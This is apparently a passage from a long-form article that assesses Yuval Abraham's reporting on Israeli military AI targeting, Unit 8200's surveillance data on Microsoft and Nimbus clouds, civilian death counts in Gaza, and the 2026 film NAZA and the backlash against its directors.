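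Two independent kinds of evidence support Abraham's account of how the army estimated deaths. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the *Times* about the same method, which used phone signals in 620 sectors of Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) found data, apparently left by mistake in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, that gave the population and number of attacks for each of 620 blocks. It could not establish for certain what the data was for, but the data fits the descriptions of the system.

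The *Times* gave a house on the edge of Gaza City as an example of how badly the method could fail. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, and most people had since left the area, so the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful. But 52 people were sheltering inside when the army struck in November 2023, and surviving relatives counted at least 42 dead. Eight officers also told the *Times* that hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In one case seven hours passed, and the strike killed two women but missed its target, who had left.

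The evidence on Lavender itself is more mixed. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the *Times* that Israel had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender, which is closer to the army's description than to Abraham's. But three officers said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant, the central claim of Abraham's article. The army denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. Other officers said they confirmed a target only after hearing the person talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. The *Times* reporting therefore supports Abraham's account of what some units did, but not his sources' broader claim that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war.

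The best evidence that the army used software to rate people is a February 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at the army's Unit 8200, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army first used in Gaza in 2021. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the talk. Human Rights Watch also analysed the talk and identified the technique as "positive unlabeled learning", in which an algorithm starts from a set of confirmed examples and searches a much larger population for people who resemble them. Most of that population has never been checked, so the method can flag people for innocent behaviour.

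Human Rights Watch concluded that the tool described in the talk was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. This is uncertain because Abraham's sources said that Lavender was developed for the current war. The talk is still hard to reconcile with the army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist, unless the army had stopped using the tool by then. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the army uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but it could not verify other technical details or document when and where the army used any of these systems.

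The 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20-second check are the most widely quoted numbers, and they still depend on the anonymous officers Abraham interviewed. The *Times* article contains none of them, and the army has published no error rate. Later academic work has repeated the figures more than it has tested them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different political regimes, lists a 10% margin of error among the features that make Lavender a tool of coercion, citing earlier publications. The only known measurement behind that figure is the hand-checked sample from October 2023.

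## Cloud companies, leaked data and NAZA, 2025 and 2026

Lavender could rate almost everyone in Gaza only because the army already held surveillance data on them. In 2025 Abraham turned to that data, the army's other uses of it and the American companies that stored it. He did most of this reporting with *The Guardian*, and much of it drew on leaked documents as well as anonymous officers.

### A language model for spoken Arabic

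In March 2025 Abraham reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and training it on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. There is little doubt it existed, because Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its leader, had described it at a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv. He said his team wanted all the Arabic data the state had ever had. One source put the training material at 100 billion words.

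The army first hoped to use an existing model, but OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its own. Existing models also handled formal Arabic but not the dialects Palestinians speak on the phone. Few transcripts of such speech exist online, so even calls with no intelligence value, such as one about meeting someone outside a school, were valuable for training. After 7 October 2023, experts from private technology companies joined the unit as reservists. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty.

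Officers would be able to ask the model about a person and get an answer drawn from scattered records. Goshen warned that such models sometimes produce answers that make no sense, and a researcher at Human Rights Watch feared that their guesses would incriminate people. Abraham's intelligence sources worried more about the number of arrests. They said the army already used smaller models to translate calls into Hebrew and pick out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation. Commanders who knew no Arabic could then choose suspects themselves, and one source said a commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month. A vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, imprisonment without charge or trial for renewable six-month terms.

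The large model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and Abraham could not establish whether the army had started using it. He warned that it would increase arrests, but he was inferring this from the smaller models. The army declined to answer specific questions and said only that professionals oversee its use of technology to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

### Unit 8200's calls on Microsoft's servers

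On 6 August 2025 Abraham and *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and *The Guardian* had obtained internal Microsoft documents. The project's main advocate was Yossi Sariel, the Unit 8200 commander whose 2021 book described a machine like Lavender. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in November 2021 and won support for a separate area within Azure.

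Until then the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure it could keep the calls of millions and search them after someone came under suspicion. Several sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units used Azure, and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, so the total does not measure the unit's call archive.

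Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but didn't have a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse.

Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its products to store civilians' calls. It said its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. One intelligence source doubted that the company's Israeli managers were unaware, since they knew the unit had run out of space for audio files. The army first said that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data.

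Microsoft's own findings are hard to reconcile with that statement. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. Six weeks later Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some services for a unit within the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but *The Guardian* identified it as Unit 8200, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

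This is the clearest case of a company changing its conduct because of Abraham's reporting. Smith credited *The Guardian*'s sources with information Microsoft could not get itself. But the review relied on Microsoft's business records, and Smith said the company had never opened the customer's files. The review therefore confirmed the storage and the use of AI services, but not what the files contained or whether officers had used them to choose targets. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity.

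### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Israel planned to move the archive to Amazon. Abraham's next investigation, published on 29 October 2025, explained why Amazon would find it harder to do what Microsoft had done. In 2021, Amazon and Google had won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its army. *The Guardian* obtained Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to the text The Wire republished, the contract bars both companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaks their terms. A company that cut Israel off would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

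Another clause dealt with foreign courts, which can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. Israeli officials wanted a warning anyway, so the contract required the company to send Israel a payment based on the telephone code of the country that issued the order. After an order from the United States (+1), the company would pay 1,000 shekels, and after one from Italy (+39), 3,900. If even that would reveal too much, it would pay 100,000 shekels to signal that data had been handed over, without indicating to whom. The payment was due within 24 hours of the transfer.

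The officials recognised that the arrangement "might collide" with American law. Former US prosecutors told *The Guardian* it was highly unusual and could breach a company's duty to keep an order secret, although other experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google called any suggestion of illegal activity false and declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Neither company answered when asked whether it had sent a coded payment. The finance ministry denied compelling companies to break the law. The documents are good evidence of what the parties agreed, but they do not show that anyone used the code.

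### Microsoft and US immigration enforcement

In February 2026 Abraham again used leaked files, this time to show that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, had more than tripled the data it kept on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform in the six months to January. The summary in +972 Magazine's *Yuval Abraham Archives* adds that ICE was using Microsoft's AI tools to analyse videos and images.

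According to Reuters (Singh, 2026), Microsoft replied that it supplied ICE with productivity and collaboration tools, that its terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and that it did not believe ICE was engaged in any. It asked Congress, the government and the courts to set clear legal limits. ICE would not discuss its investigative methods. The evidence is weaker than in the Unit 8200 story, because we cannot tell whose data it is from its growing volume, and ICE's budget and workforce were growing at the same time.

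### Counting the dead

In August 2025, two weeks after the first Azure story, Abraham and *The Guardian* published figures from a classified database in which Israeli military intelligence records the deaths of militants. It lists 47,653 people in Gaza whom the army considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, counting 7,330 deaths as certain and 1,570 as probable.

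Gaza's health ministry had by then counted 53,000 dead, without separating militants from civilians. If that total includes all 8,900 militants, the other 44,100, or 83%, were civilians. If only the militants listed as certainly dead are subtracted, the civilian share is 86%. A researcher at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks wars worldwide, said civilians very rarely made up so high a share of the dead across a whole war. Among conflicts since 1989, the program had found higher shares only in Srebrenica, Rwanda and the Russian siege of Mariupol.

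+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* overstates its finding by presenting 83% as a minimum. Its intelligence sources thought the army had killed more militants than the database recorded, because it leaves out members whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. Counting them would lower the civilian share. The magazine noted that the health ministry's total is probably also too low, perhaps by tens of thousands, but those missing deaths would raise the share only if more than 83% of them were civilians.

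The conclusion that most of the dead were civilians is much safer. In January 2025 the army's outgoing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said Israel had killed 20,000 militants. Even if he was right, 62% of the 53,000 dead would be civilians. A security source told Abraham that the army's early totals had relied on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed, while the database required intelligence on each person.

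The army confirmed that the database existed. When Abraham first asked about the figures, the army did not dispute them and described its counting method. Three weeks later, after *The Guardian* asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect. It did not give other figures or explain the change.

In September Abraham used the database again to report that only one in four of the 6,000 people Israel had arrested in Gaza appeared in it as militants. In November he reported that 98 Palestinians had died in Israeli custody since the war began and that, according to the same kind of intelligence data, dozens of them were civilians.

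### "One target at a time"

By October 2025 Abraham had interviewed dozens of soldiers and officers, and few of them thought they had taken part in genocide. He tried to explain why in *One target at a time*, an essay in +972 Magazine. It begins with a course on genocide he took at the Open University of Israel. The lecturer told the class that Israel might be destroying Gaza, but for military reasons, and so lacked the intent to destroy a group "as such" that the Genocide Convention requires.

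Abraham heard the same reasoning from soldiers. One had helped shell a block of more than ten apartment buildings, expecting to kill about 300 civilians, because a Hamas commander might have been hiding underneath. She agreed it was a massacre but said the aim had been to kill the commander. Another soldier's battalion had used drones to kill 100 unarmed Palestinians who were trying to go home. He said the purpose was to protect the troops by keeping the neighbourhood empty.

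Abraham thought that giving each killing its own military goal let people take part without asking what the killings added up to, and that this may have mattered more than obedience. It also allowed soldiers who saw themselves as liberal to work beside others who openly wanted revenge. Both could destroy Rafah, some to drive Palestinians out and others to create a buffer zone. He argued that AI made this reasoning easier to sustain, because software that can analyse a whole population never runs out of apparent targets. The rule that an army may attack only military targets then becomes a way to justify more attacks.

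Soldiers who sincerely believed their targets were legitimate pose a difficulty for Abraham because they seem to support the lecturer's argument. He answers that motives can coexist, and he finds the intent to destroy in leaders' statements and in policies such as starvation. He quotes Aharon Haliva, a former head of military intelligence, who said that 50 Palestinians must die for every Israeli killed on 7 October, whether or not they were children. Israel denies committing genocide. By Abraham's argument, the soldiers' accounts show how the killing was carried out, while the case for genocidal intent depends mostly on evidence about their leaders.

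### NAZA

Abraham and Rachel Szor made the film *NAZA* in secret over three years, interviewing 24 soldiers at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv. Most were intelligence officers who had worked on the war from behind a screen. *The Guardian* and James Wilson produced it, with Jonathan Glazer as executive producer. It premiered at Venice on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize two days later.

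One man describes software that maps every building in Gaza and predicts the naza, or collateral damage, of a strike. He says the system does not distinguish adults from children. He also says the army once approved a strike predicted to kill 500 people, well above the 300 or so in Abraham's earlier reporting. The 500 figure comes only from this anonymous speaker.

Another officer says that in hundreds of cases he knew what a family was doing just before he cleared the bombing. He could hear a baby crying, a television, or a man talking to his wife. Mushtaha (2026), who lived through the war in Gaza, writes in *The moment a human life becomes ‘collateral damage’* that he was surprised by how practised the soldiers sounded. He notes that the film does not show what followed the bombs, but says it let him see the moment before them, when someone had already counted a living person as an acceptable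 loss.

Abraham and Szor (2026) conclude in *‘NAZA’* that the mass killing of civilians was "premeditated, calculated, and intentional". They note that the target was often not in the house, and argue that the purpose was to kill, with the target incidental. When they asked the officer who had listened to the families why he approved the strikes, he said the objective was to destroy.

If the officers are telling the truth, the army knew roughly how many civilians it would kill and went ahead. Their testimony is weaker evidence that the army wanted to kill those civilians, because someone could also approve the same strike to reach a militant and accept the civilian deaths. The officer's answer supports the directors' reading, but the soldier in Abraham's essay who shelled the apartment block described her aim differently.

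### Anonymous witnesses

The film hides the soldiers' identities because they feared retaliation by the state. Viewers cannot check who they are or whether they had the access they describe. Mako reported that Eliya Cohen, whom Hamas held hostage for 505 days, dismissed them as "extras". The directors also chose to say little about why the soldiers spoke, to keep attention on the victims, which gives viewers less information for judging the soldiers. The film also does not independently confirm the earlier articles, because some of the same interviews had already appeared in them. The best outside support for the testimony is still the 2024 *New York Times* investigation into the army's limits on civilian deaths.

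Abraham and Szor said they did not grant anonymity lightly to people who admitted taking part in terrible crimes, but felt obliged to publish while the killing continued. A review in the Israeli newspaper Maariv said the film did not give a full picture of the war, but that the testimony was too grave to dismiss without hearing it.

Eyal Zamir, the army's chief of staff, called the film a "blood libel". Other officials accused the directors of revealing military secrets. Malekafzali (2026), in *The Backlash to “NAZA” Shows How Little Israeli Citizenship Really Means*, points out that these accusations contradict each other, since an invented story contains no secrets. Gadi Eisenkot, an opposition party leader, said criticism was legitimate but also called the film distorted and one-sided. Another film, *Naza: The Real Story*, was made in response.

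Ayat Abou Shmeiss, a Palestinian writer who has not seen the film and does not intend to, raised a different objection. One airstrike in Gaza killed 35 people, about a quarter of them her relatives, and she did not want to watch a soldier who might have launched it. Abou Shmeiss (2026), in *‘NAZA’ is forcing Israelis to reflect*, calls the film courageous and says it reveals decisions that Palestinians could not have uncovered themselves. Unlike some others, she does not accuse the directors of taking away Palestinians' voice. She objects that Palestinian suffering becomes the backdrop to a story about Israeli conscience, when facing these crimes ought to mean acting to stop them. The directors said they made the film to stop the war, so she and they disagree mainly about what Israelis will do after seeing it.

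### The threat to their citizenship

Culture minister Miki Zohar, who had condemned the Oscar for *No Other Land*, responded to the Venice prize by saying he would act to revoke both directors' citizenship. Mako called this highly unusual because both are Israeli citizens by birth. The population authority nevertheless said it would examine the matter seriously. On 16 September Zohar also asked the Shin Bet to investigate them for treason and said they might end up in prison, according to i24NEWS's *Miki Zohar asks Shin Bet to investigate Yuval Abraham, Rachel Szor* (2026).

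That evening the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced two bills in response to the film. One would let the state take citizenship from people who "slander" Israeli soldiers. The other would increase twentyfold the defamation damages that plaintiffs could seek from them. According to IsraelInfo's *Нетаньяху пообещал лишать гражданства авторов фильма NAZA*, Netanyahu said he wanted to hit such people in their pockets and their citizenship because their place was not with Israelis, and he asked every Zionist party in parliament to vote for the bills. It is unclear how far either bill, or the request to the Shin Bet, has advanced since September.

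Abraham said the threats would not deter them. On 24 September he and Szor announced that 56 cinemas worldwide would show the film and that it would later be free to watch online, Ynet reported. They had also offered it to cinemas in Israel for free. In the Israeli city of Ashdod, an artist had painted a mural of the two directors with the word "traitors". By 16 September another artist had changed the word to "heroes".
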